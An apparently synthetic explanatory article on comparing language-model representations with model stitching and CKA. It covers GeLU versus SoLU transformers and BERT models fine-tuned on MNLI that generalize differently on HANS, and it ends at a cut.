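# Model stitching and representation dissimilarity in GeLU and SoLU language models

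## GeLU, SoLU and two ways to compare representations

Representation dissimilarity measures express how much two neural networks differ internally. They compare the networks' representations, which are the vectors of numbers each network computes between input and output. Most early work with these measures concerned image classifiers. *Understanding the Inner-workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) applied two of them, model stitching and centered kernel alignment (CKA), to language models. Davis Brown, Charles Godfrey, Nicholas Konz, Jonathan Tu and Henry Kvinge did the work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. They wanted to know whether two models can perform alike and still represent text differently, and whether these measures can detect differences that don't show up in test scores.

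The experiments cover three sets of models. The first is a set of small transformers that differ only in their activation function, GeLU or SoLU. Stitching reduced performance less when the bottom layers came from the GeLU model than when they came from the SoLU model. The second is a group of BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They score about the same on ordinary test data but very differently on examples where word overlap between the sentences is misleading. The third is Pythia, a family of openly released language models of different sizes.

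### Neurons and activation functions

A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. In an MLP layer, a matrix turns the residual-stream vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons. An activation function transforms that list, and a second matrix shortens the result to the original vector's length so it can be added to the stream.

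Many transformers use the GeLU activation function. SoLU, the softmax linear unit, replaces one factor in it:

GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and GeLU uses it to scale each neuron separately. Large positive values pass almost unchanged, and large negative values end up near zero. The softmax exponentiates every entry and divides each result by their sum, so SoLU scales each neuron by a factor that depends on all the others in the layer.

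For the vector (4, 1, 4, 1), GeLU multiplies each 4 by sigmoid(6.8), which is 0.999, and each 1 by sigmoid(1.7), which is about 0.85, giving roughly (4, 0.85, 4, 0.85). SoLU multiplies each entry by its softmax weight. The exponentials of 4 and 1 are 54.6 and 2.7, and the four exponentials sum to 114.6, so the weights are 0.476 and 0.024 and the output is about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The large activations reduce the small ones almost to zero. SoLU shrinks a neuron's activation much less when no other neuron is active, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while activity spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size.

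Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed SoLU in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) because they could not make sense of MLP layers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. SoLU penalizes such combinations by shrinking activity that is spread over many neurons. SoLU's designers hoped that training would then push features onto single neurons.

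To test this, some of the paper's authors spent one or two minutes per neuron reading text snippets, typically 20, on which it fired strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. They did not know which model a neuron came from. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% with SoLU. At 64 layers, or about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons tested from each model, that smaller gap is five neurons, too few to rule out chance.

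The gain came with almost no increase in loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Elhage and colleagues found that each SoLU model had the same loss as a standard model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. They also ran seven standard language benchmarks and found no systematic advantage for either kind of model.

### The added LayerNorm

This equality depends on an extra LayerNorm placed directly after the activation function. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and variance, then applies learned scaling. Without this extra LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like standard models 30–50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models.

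The trouble is that LayerNorm gives the same output when its whole input is multiplied by a constant. The denominator of the softmax is exactly such a constant, the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The exponential still increases the ratio of large entries to small ones. In the example above, an input ratio of 4 to 1 becomes about 80 to 1. But LayerNorm removes differences in overall size. SoLU maps (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) to about (0.11, 0.02, 0.11, 0.02), much smaller than the 1.9 of the earlier example. Before the learned scaling, LayerNorm turns both outputs into (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature spread thinly over many neurons can therefore look negligible in the SoLU output and still reach the rest of the network at full strength.

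Elhage and colleagues called this smuggling, and they found some evidence of it. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. Still, the recovery in performance fits the same account, since loss improved once the network could use superposition again.

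The interpretability figures are also weaker evidence than they first seemed, because the authors added a caveat after publication saying they had become more pessimistic about the metric. It tests only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. Further experiments made the authors doubt that this carries over to weaker firings, especially in models built to make strong firings easy to interpret. They no longer thought the metric was a good guide for experiments on architecture.

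Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, went further and gave up on changing the architecture to get neurons that each have one meaning. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that four features are equally common and never occur together, that each predicts a different next token, and that the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise gives equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gives smuggling as the main limitation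 of SoLU, and uses it to motivate constraints on the whole network, such as training with most weights set to zero.

SoLU models are still good subjects for a comparison of representations, because they match GeLU models in loss and their designers deliberately changed the internals.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one model's representation works inside another. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method for image models in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) gave it the form that later work follows. The experimenter connects the lower layers of one trained model, the sender, to the upper layers of another, the receiver, through a small added layer called the stitch. The experimenter then trains only the stitch, keeping the layers from both models frozen.

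Write r for the sender's lower layers, A for the intact receiver, A>ℓ for the receiver's layers above layer ℓ, and S for the family of permitted stitches. With L as the loss on the task, the stitching penalty is

penalty = min over s in S of L(A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

where ∘ means that the output of the function on the right becomes the input of the one on its left. In practice gradient descent approximates the minimum on training data, and the experimenter measures the penalty on test data.

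Since L is a loss, a penalty of zero or below means that the sender's representation is at least as good for the receiver's upper layers as the receiver's own. Bansal and colleagues write "non-negative" here, which reverses the sign, but elsewhere in the paper they treat lower error as a sign of a better representation. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, correctly state that two models are compatible at a layer if the stitched model performs at least as well as the receiver.

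The test depends heavily on how much the stitch can learn. Without a stitch, two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail the test, although they compute the same thing. A powerful stitch could learn the task by itself and hide a poor sender. Bansal and colleagues therefore used simple maps, which for transformers means a linear function applied to each token's vector between blocks. As a check, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they instead retrained all the upper layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

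Linear maps also suit the residual stream because it has no preferred coordinates, unlike a layer of neurons, where the activation function acts on particular coordinates. One model's stream may hold the same information as another's in a rotated form, and a linear stitch can undo the rotation.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA involves no training and no task. The experimenter runs the same n inputs through both models and collects the representations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought the measure to neural networks, define the linear version as

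CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Up to a constant that cancels, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of X and every coordinate of Y. The same score can be computed by listing the dot products between the representations of all pairs of inputs in each model, then taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. The score runs from 0 to 1. Brown and colleagues computed it in batches with an estimator that corrects for bias.

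A small example shows how the two measures differ. Let X have two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and let Y keep only the first. The covariance matrix of X is then the 2 × 2 identity, with norm √2, and the variance of Y is 1. The squared covariances between X and Y sum to 1. CKA is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, and stays the same if X and Y are swapped.

Stitching depends on the direction. A linear stitch from X to Y recovers Y exactly by dropping the second coordinate. From Y to X, no linear map can rebuild that coordinate, and the best substitute is its mean. The receiving model will do worse if its upper layers depend on the missing coordinate, and otherwise will show no penalty. Linear regression, which Kornblith and colleagues discuss as a related index, has the same asymmetry, since X explains all the variance of Y but Y explains only half the variance of X.

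CKA can also be 0.71 when neither representation has lost information. Suppose Y has the same two coordinates as X, but with the second multiplied by ten. CKA is again about 0.71, yet a linear stitch can map either representation exactly onto the other. Kornblith and colleagues intended this behavior. CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or scaled uniformly, but not under every invertible linear map. They proved that an index unaffected by all such maps cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also argued that the relative amount of variation along different directions is meaningful, since networks trained from different starting points develop similar directions of large variation.

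CKA and stitching differ more when a representation contains irrelevant coordinates. Bansal and colleagues imagine adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. If the original is a single useful coordinate and every coordinate has variance 1, CKA between the two versions falls to about 0.03, but a stitch from the padded version can discard the noise. In their experiments on image classifiers of different widths, representations from wider networks improved narrower ones, but not the reverse. CKA could have shown that the representations differed, but not this asymmetry.

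Almudévar and Ortega (2026) formalize this asymmetry in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They prove that, if the receiver makes the best possible use of its own representation and the stitch can be any function, stitching succeeds without loss exactly when the sender's representation contains everything the receiver's contains about the task. This condition can hold in only one direction. A layer's input can always be stitched into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitch, but the output may have lost information that no stitch can restore. Showing that two representations are equivalent for a task therefore requires stitching in both directions. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, the difference between the two directions was most often near zero, but it was large for a substantial minority of pairs. The study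 covers no transformers or language models.

A low penalty is weaker evidence of similarity than it first appears. Smith and colleagues took a sender trained only on patches of plain color and a receiver trained on grayscale handwritten digits, then trained the stitch to match each color to a digit class. The receiver alone had 99.0% accuracy on its digits. The stitched model reached 100% on the colors, although the sender's input contained no digit shapes. The stitch only had to move each color's cluster of vectors to a region where the receiver outputs the matching digit. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a stitch can use directions in the sender's representation that have no effect on the sender's own behavior.

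That trick is easy with ten well-separated classes, but much harder for a linear stitch when the task is to predict the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. In a related result, Almudévar and Ortega proved that two representations that are equivalent for a detailed task are also equivalent for any coarser task derived from it, but that equivalence on the coarser task doesn't guarantee equivalence on the detailed one.

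## Stitching GeLU and SoLU language models together

Brown and colleagues stitched together very small GeLU and SoLU models trained by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who previously worked at Anthropic. The models in one pair have 3 layers and 9.4 million parameters each, and those in the other have 4 layers and 13 million. These counts include only the parameters in the layers. The file for the 3-layer SoLU model, *SoLU_3L512W_C4_Code*, is 241 MB, which at four bytes per parameter means about 60 million parameters in total. Most of the others are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions.

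Nanda released the models with TransformerLens, a software library for examining the internals of language models. According to the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the two models of each depth started from the same initial weights and were trained on the same text in the same order, so that comparing them would isolate the effect of the activation function.

### Design and results

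Brown and colleagues placed each stitch between the two models' residual streams, after the same layer in both. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in all the models, so an affine stitch has a 512 × 512 matrix and 512 offsets, about 263,000 trainable numbers in total. They trained each stitch for 2,000 steps on next-token prediction, using the validation portion of the Pile, a large and varied public collection of text.

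They also measured the losses on the Pile validation set and describe no separate held-out portion. A stitch may therefore have overfitted somewhat to the text used to score it. But every stitch had the same number of trainable parameters, so overfitting probably helped all the combinations by similar amounts.

From the smallest penalty to the largest, the order was:

1. SoLU into SoLU
2. GeLU into GeLU
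3. GeLU into SoLU
4. SoLU into GeLU

Stitching SoLU into GeLU did worse than stitching GeLU into SoLU at every layer considered, in both the 3-layer and the 4-layer pair. The losses appear as plotted curves, not in a table.

Brown and colleagues inferred from this asymmetry that GeLU models may form representations with "strictly more useful information" for the training task. They conjectured that SoLU reduces the effective capacity of the hidden layers.

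The authors included the self-stitches to check how much of the penalty comes from difficulty in training the stitch. A self-stitch only has to learn the identity matrix, which would give a penalty of zero, so any penalty above zero suggests that training fell short. SoLU's lower self-stitch penalty suggested that SoLU models are easier to stitch with. Both cross-stitches had higher penalties than either self-stitch, which the authors took as evidence that training difficulty could not fully explain the cross-stitch penalties.

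### Separating the sender from the receiver

The two cross-stitches differ at both ends. SoLU into GeLU could do worse because SoLU representations are poorer, or because GeLU's upper layers lose more performance whenever their input is slightly wrong. The self-stitches can help to separate these explanations. Brown and colleagues did not do the following calculation, which treats each penalty as a sum:

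penalty = sender effect + receiver effect + mismatch cost

The mismatch cost applies only when the two models differ. Write SG for the penalty of SoLU into GeLU, GS for GeLU into SoLU, and SS and GG for the self-stitches. Solving for the differences between the models gives

extra cost of a GeLU receiver = ½ [(SG − GS) + (GG − SS)]

extra cost of a SoLU sender = ½ [(SG − GS) − (GG − SS)]

The reported order makes both SG − GS and GG − SS positive. The first result must then be positive, so GeLU models are harder to stitch into. The second is positive only if the gap between the cross-stitches is larger than the gap between the self-stitches, and the order doesn't settle that. Some invented penalties show the difference:

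| | Into SoLU | Into GeLU |
|---|---|---|
| From SoLU | 0.02 | 0.20 or 0.12 |
| From GeLU | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If the value for stitching SoLU into GeLU is 0.20, the cross-stitches differ by 0.10 and the self-stitches by 0.03, so SoLU is a worse sender than GeLU by 0.035. If the value is 0.12, the cross-stitches differ by only 0.02, and SoLU is the better sender by 0.005. Both values give the order that Brown and colleagues reported.

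The sender calculation works equally well on raw losses, which is useful because the authors label their chart as stitching loss but discuss it in terms of penalties. Any difference between the intact GeLU and SoLU models' losses affects both gaps equally and cancels. It does not cancel in the receiver calculation, so a GeLU model with a higher loss to begin with would look harder to stitch into.

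This model's weakness is that it assumes the same mismatch penalty in both directions, whereas Brown and colleagues' hypothesis implies that the penalty differs. If GeLU's upper layers use information that SoLU's lower layers never compute, only stitching SoLU's lower layers to GeLU's upper layers will make the model perform worse. Stitching SoLU to SoLU will not, since SoLU's upper layers never learned to use that information.

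In that case the self-stitches measure only how hard it is to train a stitch, and we should subtract that difficulty from the cross-stitches before comparing them. The result depends on whether the difficulty comes from the receiver or the sender. If it comes from the receiver, we subtract the receiver's self-stitch penalty. SoLU into GeLU then has an excess of 0.15 in the first example and 0.07 in the second, against 0.08 for GeLU into SoLU, so the second example reverses the asymmetry. If it comes from the sender, we subtract the sender's self-stitch penalty instead. SoLU into GeLU then has an excess of 0.18 or 0.10, against 0.05 for GeLU into SoLU, and SoLU into GeLU would come out worse for any set of penalties in the reported order.

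The sender and receiver probably both contribute. The gradient for the stitch's matrix is the product of the sender's activation vector and the error signal passed back through the receiver, so poor scaling in either can slow training. The case for a GeLU advantage therefore depends on the sizes of the four penalties as well as their order.

### The analogy with wide and narrow networks

Brown and colleagues suggested that their result might resemble one from Bansal and colleagues, who improved narrow image networks by giving them the lower layers of wider ones, but the reverse did not help. The networks were versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, at a quarter of its normal width, normal width and double width, and they classified small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Similarly, a network trained on 10,000 images improved when it received the lower layers of one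 trained on 25,000.

In the analogy, SoLU corresponds to the narrow network and GeLU to the wide one. Stitching SoLU's lower layers into GeLU fits the analogy, since this produced the largest penalty. Stitching GeLU's lower layers into SoLU fits less well, because the wide image networks improved the narrow ones, whereas SoLU did worse with GeLU's lower layers than with its own in the self-stitch. The wider image networks were also better at the task even before stitching, while Elhage and colleagues found that GeLU and SoLU models of the same size have nearly the same loss.

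The penalty for stitching GeLU into SoLU is a problem for the claim that GeLU representations contain strictly more than SoLU representations. If an affine map could extract everything in the SoLU representation from the GeLU representation, an ideal stitch would rebuild the SoLU representation exactly and there would be no penalty. Training difficulty could explain some of the penalty, but Brown and colleagues argue that it cannot explain all of it. If they are right, the GeLU representation either lacks something that SoLU's upper layers use or holds it in a form that an affine map cannot extract. It seems more likely that each representation has something the other lacks, though SoLU may lack more.

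The capacity conjecture also depends on whether Nanda's SoLU models have the extra LayerNorm that restored the performance of Elhage and colleagues' models, which they very probably do. In TransformerLens' *HookedTransformerConfig.py*, the only SoLU option is "solu_ln", meaning SoLU followed by LayerNorm, and the settings of an older 12-layer model, Nanda's *SoLU_12L_v23_old*, use that option. If the LayerNorm is present, there is less reason to expect a large loss of capacity, and the analogy with width is weaker.

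The asymmetry could also arise if the two models perform similar computations at different layers. Brown and colleagues always joined the same layer in both models. If GeLU models finish some computations a layer earlier, their representations will already contain results that a SoLU receiver would otherwise have to compute, while SoLU representations will lack results that a GeLU receiver needs. This explanation doesn't require either model to have less capacity overall. Stitching each layer of one model to every layer of the other would test it, and these models are small enough that the test would take little compute.

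### Which text the models learned from

Brown and colleagues write that the models were pre-trained on the Pile. Nanda instead writes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that they were trained on 22 billion tokens, of which 80% came from C4, a collection of web text, and 20% was Python code. The file names support Nanda's account. The 3-layer GeLU model is named *GELU_3L512W_C4_Code*, and the 4-layer models are named *SoLU_4L512W_C4_Code* and *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*.

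TransformerLens offers a 4-layer SoLU model trained on the Pile, but it lists no 3-layer counterpart and no GeLU model of this kind trained on the Pile. The 3-layer pair must therefore be the one trained on C4 and code, and the 4-layer pair almost certainly is too. If Brown and colleagues had used the Pile-trained SoLU model in the 4-layer comparison, the two models would have differed in training data as well as activation function.

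The discrepancy changes what the self-stitches measure. A stitch trained on the Pile can adapt the frozen layers to a new kind of text while it translates between them. The stitched model might even outperform the intact one, so the penalty for a self-stitch could be negative. SoLU's self-stitch could therefore be better because a SoLU model gains more from this adaptation, not because its stitch is easier to train.

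The text changes for both models in a pair, so the change can produce an asymmetry only if it affects them differently. For example, GeLU's lower layers might generalize better to unfamiliar text. That would be a real difference between the representations, but not in how much useful information they contain for the original training task. Repeating the experiment on held-out C4 text and Python code would separate these two kinds of difference.

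### Missing controls

A self-stitch joins a model to an exact copy of itself, while a cross-stitch joins two models that were trained separately. Some of the performance gap between cross-stitches and self-stitches may therefore come from separate training rather than from the different activation functions. Stitching together two GeLU models trained from different random seeds, and likewise two SoLU models, would measure this effect, but Brown and colleagues did neither.

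Bansal and colleagues ran this kind of control on image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture from different seeds and found penalties close to zero at every layer. One of the architectures was a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to images. But next-token prediction is a more detailed task, so the mismatch between seeds could be larger in language models.

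Nanda gave both models in a pair the same starting weights, which makes the control more important. Sharing starting weights removes one source of accidental difference, but it may also leave a GeLU model and its SoLU partner more alike than two GeLU models from different seeds. TransformerLens includes replications of GPT-2 Small, a GeLU model, trained from five seeds, which would give an estimate for GeLU at a larger size.

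There are also only two independent comparisons, one for each pair of models. Penalties at different layers come from the same trained models, so agreement between layers is weaker evidence than agreement between new training runs. If the direction of the asymmetry were random in each pair, the two pairs would still agree half the time. Brown and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to much larger models. Nanda trained SoLU models of up to 340 million parameters, but the TransformerLens list has no matching GeLU models at those sizes, so someone would have to train them before running the same test on larger models.

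### LayerNorm inside the stitch

In the main text, Brown and colleagues describe the stitch as a linear layer that could in principle learn the identity function. In the appendix, they add a LayerNorm to it, which may make that impossible.

LayerNorm gives every token's vector the same length, before any learned scaling. In the usual transformer design, each layer applies its own LayerNorm to its input from the residual stream, so the first layer after the stitch can receive the same input as before. But that layer then adds its output to the stream, where length matters. Suppose the output has length 10 and two tokens' stream vectors have lengths 20 and 100. The output is half as long as the first vector and a tenth as long as the second. If the stitch has given both vectors length 50, the output is a fifth as long as each. Later layers then receive a different mixture of old and new information,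 and an affine map cannot in general restore the original lengths.

If token vectors vary more in length in the GeLU models, the added LayerNorm will do more damage to any stitch into a GeLU receiver. This would raise the penalties for both GeLU into GeLU and SoLU into GeLU, even if GeLU and SoLU representations were equally informative. Repeating the self-stitches without the LayerNorm would show how much it contributes.

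### Neurons the stitch cannot see

SoLU is meant to make each feature fall on a single neuron, but an affine stitch in the residual stream cannot detect whether it does. Suppose a feature adds the vector v to the stream. In one model, a single neuron might fire at strength 1 and contribute v, while in another, two neurons might each fire at strength ½ and contribute ½v. The stream receives v in both cases, so a stitch placed there gives the same result.

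The asymmetry between GeLU and SoLU is therefore not evidence about how interpretable their neurons are. One could study that by putting the stitch directly after the activation function in the MLP layer and allowing it only to reorder and rescale neurons. Bansal and colleagues point out that the permitted stitches determine which differences between representations the penalty ignores. If SoLU does put features on single neurons, and different training runs learn the same features, two SoLU models from different seeds should match neuron by neuron better than two GeLU models do.

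### Training the stitch on a different objective

Brown and colleagues trained each stitch on the task loss, which rewards any output that leads the receiver to good predictions. The stitch can therefore produce vectors that the receiver's own lower layers never would, as in Smith and colleagues' experiment with colors and digits. The alternative is direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own representation. In the notation of the stitching penalty, with A≤ℓ added for the receiver's own lower layers, the two objectives are

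task loss: minimize L(A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ r)

direct matching: minimize the average of ‖s(r(x)) − A≤ℓ(x)‖² over inputs x

For an affine stitch, direct matching is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution, so there is no learning rate or number of steps to choose. A self-stitch without the added LayerNorm would recover the identity and have zero penalty in both the GeLU and the SoLU models. That would remove the baseline difference that makes the published asymmetry hard to interpret.

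Direct matching is also biased, because least squares shrinks predictions toward the mean when the sender predicts a coordinate imperfectly. Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the best prediction from the sender has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The predictions then have a standard deviation of only 0.6. If the receiver's upper layers react when the coordinate is more than 1 above its mean, they react to about 16% of tokens with the true values but only about 5% with the predicted values. A stitch trained on the task loss could scale the predictions back up and recover some of the lost performance.

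The two methods are most informative together. Task-loss training can choose the least-squares map, so the best task-loss stitch cannot have a higher loss on the same training text. If a stitch did worse than the least-squares map after 2,000 steps, its training would have ended before it reached the best solution. If SoLU into GeLU still did worse than GeLU into SoLU with least-squares maps, a difference in how hard the stitches are to train would no longer plausibly explain the gap, and the case that SoLU representations lack information that GeLU models use would be stronger.

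## Finding where BERT models that generalize differently diverge

The second set of models came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), an earlier study of how much chance affects what a language model learns. BERT is a 12-layer transformer that Google pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Researchers adapt it to a task by fine-tuning, a short further training on labeled examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model judges whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Every run began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

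All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI examples kept out of training. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether models rely on shallow rules. One such rule, lexical overlap, is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, and from 5% to 55% across all the lexical-overlap examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow.

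A score of 55% is better than guessing here, even though HANS has only two labels, because all the models were also right on at least 93% of the lexical-overlap examples where the hypothesis does follow. Guessing would get about half of each kind right. Averaged over both kinds, the best model scored at least 74% and the worst about 52%. Even the best models failed on some simple constructions. No model got more than 4% of the passives right, where it had to recognize, for example, that "The student was stopped by the doctor" doesn't imply "The student stopped the doctor".

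### Two basins in the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these differences in the weights of the same 100 models. They mixed the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two models in varying proportions,

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

and measured the MNLI loss of each mixture. If the loss rises well above that of the two original models, a barrier lies between them. If it doesn't, the models are linearly connected. This is the simplest form of mode connectivity, the study of low-loss paths between trained networks.

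Juneja and colleagues used "heuristic" for models that do badly on the lexical-overlap examples and "generalizing" for those that do relatively well. Models within each group were linearly connected, but large barriers separated the two groups. The groups therefore lie in separate basins of the loss surface, at least along straight lines, though curved paths of nearly constant loss still join them.

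All 100 models were then clustered by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair, using only MNLI loss. This gave a cluster of 88 models, which averaged 30.1% on the lexical-overlap examples, and a cluster of 12, which averaged 9.6%.

Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on a different part of HANS, which tests whether a model labels every clause inside a premise as implied by it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The artist slept". Juneja and colleagues think that these models treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, so they don't learn a rule that depends on clauses.

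The clusters also differed in ordinary test accuracy, averaging 84.4% on MNLI in the larger cluster and 83.9% in the smaller one, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations. Brown and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in describing the difference between the groups as invisible in test performance. Someone looking only at MNLI scores could suspect that some models are worse, but couldn't tell what they are worse at.

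### Stitching without a trained layer

Mixing all the weights at once gives one result per pair of models, so it can't show which layers differ. To find out, Brown and colleagues took the 10 models with the highest lexical-overlap scores and the 10 with the lowest, which gives 45 pairs within each group and 100 across groups. They compared each pair by CKA and by identity stitching, in which the receiver takes the sender's representation unchanged.

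These models were all fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT, and fine-tuning seems to leave its coordinates mostly in place, so they don't need a trainable stitch to translate between coordinates. Juneja and colleagues searched for a reordering of the neurons within each attention head that would align separate runs better, and found that the runs were already aligned. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) likewise found that fine-tuning largely preserves the spatial arrangement of the representations.

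Brown and colleagues measured the stitched models' accuracy on MNLI. Stitching at early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups the two models came from. When the sender supplied more than 75% of the layers (at least 10 of the 12), stitching models from different groups reduced accuracy significantly, while stitching models from the same group still had almost no effect.

The stitches within groups provide a control that the GeLU and SoLU experiment lacked. Like the stitches across groups, they join models from separate training runs, with classifiers that started from different random weights. Separate training therefore can't by itself explain why stitches across groups lose accuracy.

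CKA separated the groups in the same late layers, but the paper states the direction incorrectly. It says that CKA between the groups "significantly exceeds" CKA within them. Since higher CKA means greater similarity, this would make a heuristic model more like a generalizing model than like another heuristic one. The authors' own conclusion, that the groups' features diverge in late layers, requires CKA to be lower between groups. So does their summary of all the layers in a single distance:

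distance = √(sum over layers of arccos(CKA)²)

The arccosine turns a CKA of 1 into a distance of 0, and lower scores into larger distances. For example, two models with a CKA of 1 in nine layers and 0.9 in the last three would be 0.78 apart. Measured by this distance, the generalizing and heuristic models form two distinct clusters. The word "exceeds" would be correct if it described the distance.

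The two measures also used different vectors. For CKA, Brown and colleagues padded every MNLI pair to 512 tokens, far more than most pairs need, and used the vectors at all positions. They describe no step that removes the padding. BERT's classifier uses only the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the input. Each batch of 1,024 vectors therefore contained two from the position the classifier uses, and probably hundreds that represented padding. Brown and colleagues also took each block's output before it was added to the residual stream, whereas the upper layers of a stitched model need the whole stream.

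*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman et al., 2023) found that models with similar representations don't always make similar predictions, so CKA alone would be weak evidence that the late differences affect the models' answers. Identity stitching gives stronger evidence because its penalty is a loss of accuracy.

### Known groups and few models

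Brown and colleagues chose the two groups by their HANS scores and note that they didn't try to cluster the models automatically. The experiment therefore shows that stitching and CKA can separate known groups using MNLI data alone, but not that these methods could have discovered the groups. One could test whether stitching can discover them by stitching all 4,950 pairs of the 100 models and clustering the models by penalty before looking at the HANS scores. That would be harder than separating the extremes, because Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary between the clusters behave in intermediate ways.

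The 190 pairs also come from only 20 models. Each model appears in 19 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many results, and a confidence interval that treats the pairs as independent will be too narrow. A sounder test would compare the real grouping with the more than 92,000 other ways to divide the models into two groups of 10. The reported difference is clear enough that it would probably be significant under this test.

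Testing more of the same models wouldn't show whether the result holds beyond this one pretrained BERT, though. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, and these models did much better on the lexical-overlap examples.

### Whether late layers choose the strategy

Brown and colleagues inferred from the late divergence that the models build generally useful features in their early layers, and that only the final layers determine whether they use word overlap or syntax. But the differences could appear late because fine-tuning changes the late layers most. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning on MNLI mainly affects BERT's top layers, so two fine-tuned models will tend to differ most there, whatever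 the reason for their different behavior.

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) also found direct evidence, in *The Heuristic Core*, that early layers matter for generalization. They fine-tuned a BERT model on MNLI, and it reached 86.7% accuracy on swapped subjects and objects, higher than any of McCoy and colleagues' models. They disabled attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, by replacing each head's output with its average. Disabling three heads, one each in layers 2, 3 and 4, cut accuracy on the swaps to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%.

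These three heads are among the nine that remained in every pruned version of the model, even versions that relied entirely on shallow rules. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model first learns to detect such simple features and later adds heads that use them to compute more complex ones.

This fits the stitching result if heuristic and generalizing models share early heads. Swapping the two models' early layers would then change little, even though removing these heads destroys the ability to generalize. A heuristic model might treat repeated words as a sign of entailment, while a generalizing model's later layers combine the same signal with information about word order. Brown and colleagues' account is therefore plausible, but it doesn't imply that the early layers are irrelevant to a model's strategy.

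MNLI accuracy could also miss an early difference, such as one in layer 3 that matters only when subjects and objects are swapped. The two groups score almost the same on MNLI, so few of its examples can depend on how the groups differ. Brown and colleagues also tested the stitched models on the lexical-overlap examples and again saw distinct differences at the final stitching layer.

The direction of the stitch matters for locating the strategy. Suppose we put the lower layers of a generalizing model under the upper layers of a heuristic one. If accuracy on the lexical-overlap examples stays low until the generalizing model supplies 10 layers, the late layers determine the strategy. If accuracy rises after three or four layers, the early layers contain a difference that the heuristic model's upper layers can use.

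### How a trained stitch hides a shortcut

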